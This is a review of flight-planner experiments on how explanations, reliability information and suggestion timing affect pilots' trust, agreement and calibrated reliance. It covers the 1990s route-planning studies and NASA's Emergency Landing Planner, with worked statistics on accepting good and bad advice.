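# Explaining an automated flight planner's recommendations: effects on pilots' trust, agreement and calibrated reliance

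## Diversion decisions, planning aids, and what trust and reliance mean

An automated flight planner is software that evaluates routes or landing sites for an aircraft and recommends one. The operator, who may be a pilot, an airline dispatcher or a person on the ground supervising several aircraft, accepts the recommendation or chooses something else. Since the 1990s, researchers have run experiments in which operators use these planners, varying what the display shows: the recommendation alone, the reasons for it, or how often the planner is right. The added information might lead operators to trust the planner more, follow its advice more often, or better distinguish its good advice from its bad. Any of these effects can occur without the others, so each needs its own term.

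Many of the experiments concern diversions. A diversion is a landing at an airport other than the planned destination.

### The decision to divert

Crews divert because of bad weather at the destination, a failure on the aircraft, or a seriously ill passenger. The pilots have to decide whether to divert and where to go. Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, interviewed three experienced pilots about this task and showed them two mock-up planners. Three interviews are very few, and the researchers presented them as work in progress, but they give a good picture of the job. One airline pilot estimated that he had diverted four or five times in twelve years. Although diversions are rare, the pilots described looking ahead throughout a flight to see which airports around them could take the aircraft, and some airlines require their crews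 to have a valid fallback ready.

In the United States, the pilot in command and the aircraft dispatcher, who works on the ground, share the decision. For domestic airline flights, the Code of Federal Regulations makes them jointly responsible for planning and releasing the flight (*Responsibility for operational control*, 2014). The dispatcher then monitors the flight's progress, and cancels or redispatches it if either of them thinks it cannot continue safely as planned. Both must sign the release, and they may do so only if both believe the flight can be safe (*Responsibility for dispatch release*, in the eCFR, the code's continuously updated online edition). The pilot has a larger role in the air, where the eCFR gives the pilot in command full control and authority in the operation of the aircraft.

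After an engine failure, the law largely determines where the pilot must land. *Engine inoperative* (2013), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires landing at the nearest suitable airport "in point of time", meaning the one the aircraft can reach soonest. If an aircraft with three or more engines has lost only one, the pilot may fly to a more distant airport that he reasonably judges to be just as safe. In making that judgement, he must consider the malfunction, the aircraft's altitude, weight and fuel, the weather on the way and at the possible landing points, the traffic, the terrain, and his familiarity with the airport.

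Schiff's *Obligated to land* describes a British Airways Boeing 747 that lost an engine shortly after leaving Los Angeles for London in February 2005. The captain consulted the airline's technical staff in England and continued the eleven-hour flight. Airlines have their own reasons to prefer that a flight continue. All three pilots interviewed by Storath and colleagues said that cost and effort for their employer were among the factors that can affect a diversion decision. According to a circular from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, US accident investigators recommended that it instruct airlines not to suggest continuing a flight for the sake of the schedule.

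Time pressure varies widely. A passenger with a heart attack needs a hospital soon, and fuel always limits the time available, but a crew can also have plenty of time and little attention to spare. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, describe Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380. In 2010 one of its engines broke apart during the climb out of Singapore and sprayed the aircraft with debris. The crew worked through alerts for more than 90 minutes, some of which directed them to repeat actions they had already taken, while a fuel leak left the aircraft increasingly unbalanced. They made progress once they set the list of alerts aside and asked what was still working. The alerting system could not assess the situation as a whole and adapt its instructions. In 2007 the crew of an American Airlines MD-82 with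 an engine on fire interrupted the fire checklist several times for other tasks, such as telling the flight attendants that they were returning to St. Louis, and the delay contributed to further failures.

In such conditions the crew has to compare airports on many criteria. One mock-up by Storath and colleagues lists about twenty criteria for each of seven airports, close to 150 values in all. The criteria include flight time, fuel left on arrival, runway length and width, braking conditions, the type of approach, head- and crosswinds, the weather now and on the route, the expected wait, and whether the airport can refuel or repair the aircraft. In a medical emergency, the distance to a hospital and the chance of getting a rescue helicopter also matter. Traffic at the airport matters less, because a crew that declares an emergency gets priority.

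### What a planner adds and what it lacks

Gathering all this is the laborious part of a diversion decision, and software does it fast. NASA's diversion planner combines weather reports and forecasts with the state of the aircraft, the terrain and the runways to estimate the risk of each landing site. *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* (Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, 2016) tested the planner with airline pilots. It is meant to save the operator work, and the pilots in the German interviews saw a similar benefit. The two airline pilots among them valued quick access to information more than the suggestion of an airport. One was confident that he could make similarly good decisions without the tool, but with a much higher workload.

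A planner can process its data correctly and still recommend an airport that the pilot has good reason to refuse, because the data may leave out something important. Storath and colleagues asked their pilots to imagine that the best-rated airport lay inside a no-fly zone, created by political disturbances, that the software had no record of. The same pilots named considerations that were missing from the mock-ups: how the passengers were feeling, what medical equipment an airport had, and how well the pilot knew the airport. One of them had once decided against a second approach in bad weather because the people on board already felt so unwell. In another case he had picked an airport largely because he knew it had the infrastructure he needed. The American engine-failure rule also lists familiarity with the airport as a factor.

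In the interviews, the airline pilots insisted that they never trust anything blindly and always check. Yet one pilot, asked whether he would worry about missing information or a miscalculation, said that if he had to approach the system that way he would not use it at all, because it would occupy him more than making the decision himself. Checking protects pilots from bad advice, but it is also work that the planner was supposed to save them.

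Designers try to ease this by making the planner more transparent. Transparency is how much the display shows of the planner's evaluation, reasoning and limits. One form of it is an explanation, which states why the planner rates or recommends an option as it does, for instance that a strong crosswind counts against a runway. Reliability information describes how often the planner is right, or how likely it is to be right in this case. It is easily confused with a success probability, which is the planner's estimate of the chance that the approach and landing will succeed at the first attempt. A recommendation can be right even when the runway's success probability is only 55 per cent, because every other runway within reach may be worse. Recommending a runway with a 95 per cent chance can be wrong if a closer one offers 97 per cent.

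### Trust and trustworthiness

The most widely used definition of trust comes from research on organisations. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. Trust in this sense requires having something to lose, which is a reason for some caution about ratings that pilots give in a simulator, where a bad choice of airport injures nobody.

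Mayer and colleagues distinguished trust from predictability and cooperation. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but his predictability does not lead employees to make themselves vulnerable to him. People also cooperate with colleagues they distrust when a manager would punish any betrayal, or when they have no alternative. Similarly, a pilot may know exactly how a planner will rank the runways and still not want to depend on it, and another may follow it without trusting it at all.

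Mayer and colleagues meant their definition of trust for a party that seems to act with a will of its own, which a route-finding algorithm hardly does. Lee and See (2004) adapted the idea for machines in *Trust in Automation*, a review that much of the later work on pilots builds on. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation marked by uncertainty and vulnerability. They thought it a mistake to define trust as a willingness or an intention. In their account, beliefs about the automation shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the automation, and that intention leads to reliance, which is a behaviour, if circumstances permit.

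The questionnaires that researchers give to pilots mostly do not capture the fine distinction between an attitude and a willingness. The scale that Sadler and colleagues used has one item about expecting the planner to lead to positive outcomes and another about feeling comfortable relying on its recommendations in future. For experiments of this sort, trust can therefore be defined loosely as the operator's attitude, a willingness to depend on the planner when something is at stake. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire, and it is distinct from what the operator then does.

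Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the planner. A trustworthy planner is competent and dependable enough to deserve trust in a given use. The distinction goes back to Mayer and colleagues. *Justice, Trust, and Trustworthiness* (Colquitt and Rodell, 2011) defines trustworthiness as the ability, benevolence and integrity of the party one might trust, and trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to that party. (Regulators' uses of "trustworthy" add legal and ethical requirements.) Benevolence and integrity are odd criteria for software, and Lee and See replaced the list with performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably it does it. Process is how its algorithms work and whether they suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the operator is using it for that.

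Roughly, reliability information helps pilots judge the planner's performance, and an explanation helps them judge its process. A pilot who reads that the planner rejected a runway because of its crosswind learns something about how the planner works, but nothing directly about how often it is right. Lee and See expected people to draw inferences from one to the other. They thought that good information on all three bases of trust could make trust more appropriate, but that merely making the information available would not ensure this.

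Trust belongs to the operator and trustworthiness to the planner, so either can be present without the other. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) reports experiments in which an automated aid deserved trust for its task but did not get it. Students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs, each shown for three quarters of a second, and saw an automated detector's verdict only after giving their own. They then chose whether to earn cafeteria coupons for their own correct answers or for the detector's on ten randomly chosen trials. Of the students who had learned that the detector was far more accurate than they were, 81 per cent chose their own answers. In one experiment, 23 per cent of the participants explained that they trusted the detector less than they trusted themselves.

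Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of the reverse. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

### Reliance and agreement

Reliance means acting on the planner's advice, with or without checking it. Trust is one of several influences on reliance. Lee and See also mention workload, operators' confidence in their own skill, and lack of time to engage the automation. One of the German pilots added a legal motive. He said that if something went wrong, a screenshot from an officially certified tool would help him defend his decision before a judge. A pilot who follows a planner for that reason relies on it but might report little trust in it on a questionnaire.

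Agreement is a weaker notion than reliance. It means only that the operator's choice or rating matches the planner's, whether or not the planner is right or its advice made any difference. A pilot who had already settled on Denver when the planner recommended it agrees with the planner without having relied on it. Agreement can be logged by computer. Sadler and colleagues recorded whether the pilot executed the recommended diversion, but such a record doesn't show the pilot's reasons.

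Parasuraman and Riley (1997) provide the field's two standard terms for faulty reliance. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can appear as poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, often because of frequent false alarms. They also define abuse, in which designers or managers automate a job without regard to the consequences for the people doing it. These categories are broad enough to cover switching a system on and off, so narrower definitions are more useful for a planner that makes one recommendation at a time. Overreliance is accepting bad advice, and underreliance is rejecting good advice. Calibrated reliance, which some researchers call appropriate reliance, is accepting advice when it is good and rejecting it when it is bad.

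The term "calibrated" comes from the literature on trust, and its meaning changed slightly when it was applied to behaviour. Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in the automation and the automation's capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is overtrust, which tends to lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of them is distrust, which tends to lead to disuse. But an overall match is of limited help in judging a particular recommendation. If a planner is right four times out of five and the pilot believes exactly that, that trust is well calibrated, but the pilot still does not know whether the current recommendation is wrong.

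Lee and See's terms for what is missing are resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When it is poor, a large change in the automation's capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function of the automation or a particular moment. A pilot whose trust is highly specific would rely on the planner for runway lengths, where its data are good, and become wary when a storm is moving faster than the last forecast allowed for. Pilots need this kind of discrimination to calibrate their reliance on single recommendations. An explanation could plausibly provide it if it shows the pilot that the planner has used an outdated forecast, but it might only make the advice sound more convincing.

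### Four outcomes and a worked example

Advice counts as good if the recommended option is the right choice given what was knowable at the time, including facts the planner lacked. The operator can accept or reject either good or bad advice, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is good** | Appropriate acceptance | Underreliance (disuse) |
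| **Advice is bad** | Overreliance (misuse) | Appropriate rejection |

Agreement is how often pilots accept the planner's recommendations, whether those recommendations are good or bad. Calibrated reliance means accepting the good ones and rejecting the bad ones. A change that leads pilots to accept more of both raises agreement, but whether it improves decisions depends on how many more of each they accept.

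Dzindolet and colleagues measured misuse and disuse separately in another experiment with the soldier photographs. This time the students saw the detector's answer before giving their own. Their estimated error rate was 0.27 when the detector was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, so they were more prone to misuse than to disuse. This held whether the detector was accurate 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time. Scoring is easy when there are only two possible answers, because anyone who rejects a wrong answer is right. A pilot who has to divert can choose among many airports, so one who rejects a bad recommendation may pick something worse, and one who rejects a good recommendation may find another airport that is just as good.

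An invented example shows how far agreement and calibration can diverge. For simplicity, it assumes that rejecting bad advice always leads to a good choice and rejecting good advice always leads to a bad one. A planner makes 100 recommendations, 80 good and 20 bad. Without explanations, the pilot accepts 64 good ones and 12 bad ones. With explanations, he accepts 72 good ones and 16 bad ones.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
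|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted, of 80 | 64 (80%) | 72 (90%) |
| Bad advice accepted, of 20 | 12 (60%) | 16 (80%) |
| Agreement, of 100 | 76 | 88 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 64 + 8 = 72 | 72 + 4 = 76 |
| Gap between the acceptance rates | 20 points | 10 points |

In the example, the explanations raise agreement from 76 to 88 and correct decisions from 72 to 76, but they also halve the gap between the acceptance rates for good and bad advice, from 20 points to 10 (last row). This gap is a simple measure of how well the pilot can tell good advice from bad. It would be 100 points for a pilot who always can, and zero for one who accepts everything or, on average, for one who tosses a coin. With explanations, the pilot is more willing to accept whatever the planner recommends, and the increase is larger for bad advice.

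Why do correct decisions go up all the same? Because most of the advice is good, so that leaning towards acceptance pays. A pilot who accepted every recommendation without reading it would make 80 correct decisions, more than the pilot in either column, with a gap of zero. The gain therefore depends on the planner. If *g* is the share of good recommendations, *a* the acceptance rate for good advice and *b* the acceptance rate for bad advice, the share of correct decisions is

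*g* × *a* + (1 − *g*) × (1 − *b*).

The explanations raise *a* by 0.1 and *b* by 0.2, which changes the share of correct decisions by 0.1*g* − 0.2(1 − *g*). The share therefore rises only when *g* is above two thirds. With a planner that was right half the time, the same explanations would lower correct decisions from 60 in 100 to 55. Counting correct decisions also gives all mistakes equal weight. In the example, the explanations prevent 8 rejections of good advice and add 4 acceptances of bad advice, so the pilot is worse off with them if accepting bad advice does more than twice as much harm as rejecting good advice. That is quite possible in aviation, since needlessly rejecting an airport may only waste some time and fuel, while a wrongly accepted airport may have a runway too short for the aircraft.

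If the researchers had shown the pilot only the 80 good recommendations, they would have seen only that acceptance rose from 80 to 90 per cent. They could not have told whether the explanations had taught him to spot every bad recommendation or persuaded him to stop checking, because the experiment would have included no bad recommendations. Including a few would help, but would give only a rough estimate of how often pilots accept them. Without any, researchers can still measure trust and agreement, but not calibration.

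## The 1990s route-planning experiments: what happens when the planner suggests a poor route

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots four route-planning problems, including one they had chosen because they knew the planner would suggest a poor route for it.

Brittleness is a planner's tendency to fail in conditions its designers did not anticipate. Because designers cannot foresee every situation, they usually leave the decision to a person, who is supposed to notice when the software has gone wrong. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, call this the typical "safety valve". The experiment tested how well this safeguard works, and whether it works less well when the planner does more of the planning.

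In each problem, the aircraft had recently taken off, there were thunderstorms ahead, and the pilot had to decide what to do. The problems involved changes of route, and the pilots did not have to find another airport.

### Three versions of one planner

The planner ran on a computer with two screens. One showed a map with the route, the current weather and a one-hour forecast. The other listed the turbulence along each leg of a route and compared up to four routes by arrival time, distance and remaining fuel. Every pilot had these displays, but the versions of the planner differed in who came up with the routes and when.

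In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on one waypoint after another, and the computer worked out the best altitudes, the fuel and the arrival time. It did not suggest routes. The second version also let the pilot ask for a route by setting the most turbulence and precipitation he would accept. The computer then found the shortest route within those limits. In the automatic version, the computer displayed a complete alternative as soon as it detected a problem with the original route, so the suggestion was there when the pilot started work. For this suggestion, the computer searched for a route with no turbulence or precipitation. The pilot could still change the limits and ask again, or sketch a route himself.

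Layton and colleagues randomly assigned ten pilots to each version. The pilots came from eight major airlines and had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Training took about half of the three-hour session. The pilots then all worked through the problems in the same order, thinking aloud so that the researchers could record their reasoning as well as their choices.

### When the suggestion was sound

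The first flight was from Portland to Northbrook, with a solid line of thunderstorms across the route. All 30 pilots went north of it. With each of the two versions that could suggest routes, nine of the ten pilots took the computer's northern route. Of the ten pilots who sketched their routes, only two chose that route, and six flew farther north, leaving more room around the storm. The probability of differences this large arising by chance was below 0.4 per cent on a chi-square test.

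The recordings suggest why. Pilots who sketched had to build their routes leg by leg. At one waypoint they had to choose between turning towards the destination and staying north for another leg, so they zoomed in and saw how close the direct leg came to the forecast storm. Some then wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved farther north than forecast. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 looked at it on the national map, where it seemed fine, and did not examine that turn closely. They had the same weather data as the others, but nothing in the task led them to look at the weather near the turn.

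Both northern routes were reasonable, so pilots who took the suggestion were no worse off. On the second flight, from Oakland to Joliet, a suggestion helped. Four of the ten pilots who sketched went south of the storm, into headwinds that increased fuel use by about 3 per cent and flight time by eight minutes. Three pilots in that group had never looked at the winds. With the other two versions, 19 of 20 pilots went north.

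### The flight to San Antonio

The planner's poor suggestion came on the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio. Thunderstorms were scattered over a large area, some reaching 43,000 feet, above the aircraft's ceiling of 33,000. The planner treated the weather forecast as certain and searched for a route without any forecast turbulence or precipitation. The route it found, to the east, passed between two large, severe storms and extremely close to the forecast position of an intense one. Summer thunderstorms in Texas are notoriously changeable, and the two storms could have merged across the route, a risk the planner's model could not represent.

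A western route was the more reasonable choice. The planner would suggest one if the pilot accepted light turbulence and light precipitation, but pilots with the automatic version saw the eastern route first. Layton and colleagues had predicted that some of these pilots would choose the eastern route for that reason.

| Pilots, out of 10 per version | Sketching | Suggestion on request | Automatic suggestion |
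|---|---|---|---|
| **Portland flight:** took the computer's sound route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| **Portland flight:** worked out routes on both sides of the storm | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **San Antonio flight:** took the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **San Antonio flight:** worked out more than one kind of route | 5 | 3 | 9 |

One pilot who sketched chose the eastern route, as did three with suggestions on request and four with automatic suggestions. Smith, McCoy and colleagues write in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* that one design caused "four times as many pilots" to accept a poor change of route. The ratio is correct, but it compares four pilots with one. Layton and colleagues give no significance test for these choices. If the version made no difference, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one between the sketching and automatic versions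 would be about 0.30 by Fisher's exact test, which suits small tables. Combining the two versions with suggestions, seven pilots of 20 against one of ten, gives about 0.21. The result is in the direction the researchers predicted, but on these numbers alone it could easily be chance. Only one more pilot chose the route with automatic suggestions than with suggestions on request, so the experiment cannot show whether unrequested suggestions do more harm than requested ones.

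The pilot who found the eastern route by sketching agreed with the planner but did not rely on it, since he had never seen its suggestion. Some of the four pilots in the automatic group might also have chosen that route without a suggestion.

Most of the automatic group rejected the poor route. Four of the ten pilots accepted it, whereas nine had accepted the sound suggestion on the Portland flight. This suggests some ability to tell good advice from bad, but the comparison rests on one problem of each kind, and the problems differed in much more than the quality of the advice. Because the order was fixed, every pilot also saw two sound suggestions before the poor one, which may have made them less wary.

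Airlines' figures rarely allow even this rough comparison. Aerospace America reports that dispatchers at Alaska Airlines accepted 32 per cent of the suggestions from Flyways, a route-planning program, in a six-month trial that began in mid-2020, but this figure measures only how often they agreed with the program. Dispatchers there still make the decision, according to OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026).

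### How the suggestion worked on the pilots

Layton and colleagues describe one pilot who used the automatic version. He compared the suggested eastern route with the original one before looking at any weather. He then sketched a western route and checked it for turbulence. Moderate turbulence was forecast on the last third of the flight, so he took the eastern route instead. In the debriefing, he said he would prefer the western route.

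Several others in the automatic group reasoned similarly. They rejected the western route on a single criterion and saw no other plausible option, so they accepted the planner's suggestion. They did not compare the two routes overall, and they showed no sign of considering what would happen to the eastern route if the forecast was wrong.

The researchers' central explanation is that an early suggestion narrows the options a pilot considers, because it supplies the first candidate and becomes the default if the next one fails. It also affects how a pilot reads the data. The route display showed turbulence by default, so the western route's weakness was easy to find. The eastern route came from a search that had excluded forecast turbulence, so pilots who checked it against the same forecast would have found little wrong. They had to use their own knowledge of thunderstorms to see the problem.

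The pilot who sketched the eastern route also rejected a route on one criterion, although he had received no suggestion. He chose each next waypoint by its distance from the nearest storm, which took him east before he had considered the western route as a whole. He too preferred the western route in the debriefing. Sketching also led one pilot all the way around the eastern side of the storms, using 24 per cent more fuel than the western route needed. The researchers therefore suggest keeping the planner but having it display the best route of each kind, such as one on either side of a storm, so that the pilot has to look at the weather to choose between them. They add that pilots might then fixate on the displayed routes and miss a better one.

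### Did the pilots simply save effort?

A simpler explanation is that the suggested route was already on the screen and finding another took effort. This is hard to rule out for the Portland flight. None of the 20 pilots who could get suggestions worked out a route on the other side of the storm, and most looked only briefly at the map. The suggestion was sound, so this was also a sensible way to save time.

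It explains the San Antonio flight much less well. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out more than one kind of route, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the group that received suggestions on request, a statistically significant difference. The comparison with the sketching group probably favors the automatic group a little, since its pilots began with one route on the screen and needed only one more to count. Even so, only one pilot in the automatic group did not work out another kind of route, so at least three of the four who accepted the poor route had done so first.

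Effort may have mattered at a later stage. Dropping a route over one flaw is quicker than weighing two routes on everything that matters, and accepting the one that remains is quicker than looking for a third. The effort explanation fits the group with suggestions on request better than the automatic group. Only three pilots in the on-request group worked out more than one kind of route, and only one looked at the winds, compared with five in each of the other groups. The paper reports no decision times or workload ratings, which would have helped separate the two explanations. As things stand, the pilots' reasoning supports the researchers' account for the automatic group, and effort may explain why the search stopped where it did.

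Layton and colleagues object to "overreliance" as an explanation here, calling the term too shallow to guide design. The four pilots did over-rely on the planner in the sense that they accepted bad advice, but most of them had looked for alternatives and evaluated them badly rather than trusting the computer blindly.

### Dispatchers, and a later test

Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. Smith and colleagues (1997) draw on both groups and argue that a suggestion can sway a decision when it comes early in a person's own evaluation of the problem. The figures of one, three and four for the poor route cover only the pilots, so they do not show whether dispatchers were as susceptible.

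If timing is what matters, people should do better when they work on the problem before seeing the computer's answer. The experiment with pilots did not test this directly, because the pilots who sketched never received a suggestion and no version withheld one until the pilot had explored the problem. *Weasel*, by Hayes, Larson and Ravinder, did vary the order, but in a different field. Their software listed ways in which an enemy might position its forces, and 18 members of the US armed forces used it on three scenarios. For one scenario, the list left out the cases in which the enemy covered every approach.

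One participant made that omission when working by hand. With the software's list available, either three or five did (the paper gives both figures). Four of the five had drawn up their own solutions before seeing the computer's, so working first gave them no obvious protection. But two of the three procedures had participants work first, so three or four of the five would be expected even if the order made no difference, and the experiment leaves open whether delaying the suggestion helps. Average quality did not fall. Hayes and colleagues suggest that an incomplete list may be less dangerous than a single risky route, which is plausible because a user can add to a list.

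### How much the planner did, and how much it explained

Each of the three versions automated more of the search for a route than the last, as Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Recommendations*, which tested a similar effect with 32 pilots. The 1990s researchers did not vary how fully the planner explained the resulting route. They also did not report ratings of trust, although they quote several enthusiastic pilots, one of whom compared using the planner to "delegating responsibility". Their results therefore concern agreement and the acceptance of bad advice, and provide little evidence about trust.

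Before each problem, the experimenter gave the pilots with the automatic version a short explanation: the computer had based its suggestion on "constraints of no turbulence and no precipitation", and they could accept it, keep the original route or develop their own. For the San Antonio flight, the stated reason was true, since the eastern route avoided all the turbulence and precipitation in the forecast. But the explanation left out the assumption that the forecast would hold, and that assumption made the route dangerous. All ten pilots heard the same wording, so the experiment cannot show whether a fuller explanation would have led more of them to reject the route.

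## The Emergency Landing Planner experiment: explanations for good and bad recommendations

Twenty years later, Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014), in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, did vary the explanation while keeping the planner the same. They gave 12 airline pilots six diversions to work through. In three of them, the pilot had information relevant to the choice that the planner lacked. The US Air Force Research Laboratory sponsored the study, and Lyons and colleagues published it as a journal article in 2016.

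NASA developed the Emergency Landing Planner between 2007 and 2012 as a cockpit aid for serious emergencies, such as fires, physical damage and failed controls, according to slides by Brandt, Russell and colleagues titled *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*. A damaged aircraft may turn easily to the left but hardly at all to the right, or it may have to land much faster than usual. Pilots have little experience of flying aircraft in that condition, so they may misjudge which runway is safest.

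### How the planner ranks landing sites

The planner first finds routes that the aircraft can fly. *The Emergency Landing Planner Experiment*, by Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues, describes the version that NASA installed in a flight simulator in 2010. This version generates 1,000 points in the airspace around the aircraft and joins each to its 100 nearest neighbours, forming a network of about 100,000 possible flight segments. The network includes an approach point for every runway within range. A standard search method, A*, then looks for the least risky routes through the network. At each step it extends the partial route with the lowest sum of risk so far and estimated remaining risk, and it typically examines only about a fifth of the segments. A second search straightens and shortens the routes it finds. The whole process takes less than six seconds, so pilots can ask for a new list as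 the aircraft moves or the weather changes. In a demonstration by NASA Ames Research Center (2011), the planner draws a right turn with a 40-mile radius for an aircraft that has a hole in its left wing and difficulty turning right.

The ranking depends on the estimate of risk. Meuleau, Plaunt and colleagues, in *An Emergency Landing Planner for Damaged Aircraft*, give the formulas for an earlier version, from 2009. They measured risk as the expected number of deaths, including deaths on the ground, and built it up from probabilities for each stage of the flight. For a stretch of the route, the probability of keeping control is

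*P* = (*p* × *w*^*S*)^*D*

where *p* is the probability that the damaged aircraft stays under control for one nautical mile, *w* is the probability that an undamaged aircraft gets through a mile of light bad weather, *S* is the severity of the weather from 1 to 5, and *D* is the distance in nautical miles. The designers set *w* at 0.9. Even an undamaged aircraft in an extreme thunderstorm therefore has a probability of 0.9^5, or about 0.59, of getting through each mile. Every turn lowers the total further.

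The planner estimates an approach's probability of success from the cloud base and visibility. The cloud base carries no penalty if it is at least 1,000 feet above the decision altitude, the height at which the pilot must be able to see the runway or climb away. Below that, the probability falls steadily, reaching zero at the decision altitude. Visibility is treated the same way, with no penalty at three miles or more and a probability of zero at half a mile. The planner multiplies the two figures, so a cloud base 600 feet above the decision altitude (0.6) and a visibility of two miles (also 0.6) together give 0.36. Two mediocre conditions can therefore make a bad approach, and an explanation that names only one would leave out much of the reason.

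The planner assumes that an aircraft needs about 40 feet of runway for every knot of ground speed at touchdown. An aircraft approaching at 190 knots needs 7,600 feet in still air but 6,400 feet into a 30-knot headwind. The planner also considers crosswind, runway width and landing speed. The 2009 version included an airport's emergency services as well, because good ones save lives when a landing goes wrong.

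The calculation can produce a ranking that looks odd on a map. In one test case, the planner's first choice for an aircraft over Arizona was runway 03 at Flagstaff, although runway 21 at the same airport was closer and had better winds. Approaching runway 21 would have meant flying through a line of thunderstorms. When the designers reduced the aircraft's range so that it could no longer go around the storms, the planner put Winslow first.

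Several of the numbers in the formulas were guesses. The designers admitted that 0.59 per mile might be too low. They also included a factor of 0.99 per mile in case the damage got worse, which they described as a mild bias towards closer airports. Over 100 nautical miles, that factor alone reduces the estimated chance of arriving to 37 per cent. Such figures can rank runways sensibly even if they are not credible as probabilities. Meuleau and colleagues called them a rough way to rank the options and wrote that they did not intend to show pilots the figures.

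### Long runways in bad weather

In the 2010 simulator experiment, pilots saw the options in order of risk, up to five on a page. Under each one, two-letter codes marked the main problems, such as RL for runway length and CE for a low cloud ceiling. The small, monochrome screen had no room to show how serious each problem was.

Five crews of professional pilots each spent two days in the simulator and flew 16 runs. They had the planner on some runs and one of two simpler aids on the others. One aid listed nearby airports grouped by runway length. The other ranked runways with the planner's risk model but ignored the weather on the way and did not draw a route. In mild weather, the planner gave no measurable advantage, because a large airport nearby was usually the best choice and the crews found it without help. In bad weather, it generally led to faster decisions. In a few very hard cases,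 crews took more than 20 minutes to decide with the list of nearby airports and four or five minutes with the planner.

Many pilots preferred a long runway in bad weather to a shorter one in good weather. Several crews chose the 13,000-foot runway at Colorado Springs, which the planner ranked low because of a strong crosswind and one-mile visibility in blowing snow. Almost all of them lost control and crashed. The planner's first choice had only 7,000 feet of runway, but visibility was good and a strong headwind blew straight down it. The crews that went there generally landed safely.

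Meuleau and colleagues concluded that airlines should train pilots to put wind and weather before runway length. Ho and colleagues concluded instead that the pilots might have chosen differently if the display had shown them how risky the long runway was. Either could be right. The evidence from five crews is anecdotal, as the researchers warned of many of their results. They also did not report which aid the crews were using when they chose Colorado Springs, and a list grouped by runway length might have encouraged the preference for long runways that caused the crashes.

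### Twelve pilots and three displays

Ho and colleagues replaced the simulator with PowerPoint slides that the pilots clicked through at their own pace. Ten of the 12 pilots were captains and two were first officers, and all had flown more than 5,000 hours. In each scenario, an undamaged aircraft had to divert to one of the airports around Denver. For each diversion, the pilots saw five options, with a map of the planner's route to each.

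The three displays each added something to the one before.

- **Control** gave the data: the weather report, the runway, its distance and the approach. It also rated the airport's medical care, maintenance, airline support, passenger services and fuel, which the planner did not take into account.
- **Value** added a success probability for each option, coloured from blue for excellent (90 per cent and above) to red for unacceptable (40 per cent and below).
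- **Logic** added a rating for each of the three stages (en route, approach and runway), with a reason. One example read: "Runway: Unacceptable – The landing crosswind is too high for a safe landing."

The researchers explained in training that a 34 per cent chance of success did not mean a 66 per cent chance of crashing, since a pilot who missed the first approach could try again or go elsewhere. The figure also did not measure the planner's reliability. Value and Logic nonetheless showed pilots the kind of number that the designers had meant to keep from them. NASA later built a successor to the planner. Pilots found its numeric output misleading, and Brandt and colleagues report that the display changed to words.

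Each pilot worked through two scenarios with each display, and the researchers varied the order. In each scenario, he first rated the safety of the five options on the planner's scale, from excellent to unacceptable, considering only the flight and the landing. He then ranked the options from best to worst, taking everything into account, including the reason for the diversion. After completing both scenarios with a display, he answered seven questions about his trust in the planner, and his answers were added up to a score between 7 and 49.

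The planner normally lists its options in ranked order, but the researchers shuffled them so that the pilots would do their own ranking. Pilots using Control therefore never learned which option the planner ranked highest, and any agreement with its ranking was independent. Value and Logic both showed the planner's assessment, but only Logic explained it. The effect of the explanation is therefore the difference between Logic and Value, but the study's clearest differences are between Logic and Control.

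### Trust, safety ratings and preferences

Trust was lowest with Control and highest with Logic. The test gave F(2,22) = 4.92, where F compares the variation between the displays with the variation they do not account for. If the displays had made no difference, a result this large would occur about 2 per cent of the time. In pairwise comparisons, only Control and Logic differed reliably. The experiment provides fair evidence that pilots trusted the planner more when they had both its estimates and its reasons, but it does not show that the reasons added anything beyond the estimates. Some of the trust questions were also hard to answer after using Control. For example, one asked whether the pilot would follow the planner's top recommendation without hesitation, but pilots using Control had not seen one.

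Pilots' ratings of whether the planner "was transparent" did not differ reliably between the three displays. The researchers suggest that pilots could not judge transparency until they had seen all of them. Higher transparency ratings went with higher trust (a correlation of 0.48), but to reach the significance they report, the researchers must have counted each pilot's three pairs of answers separately. Pilots who liked the planner may also have given it high marks for everything.

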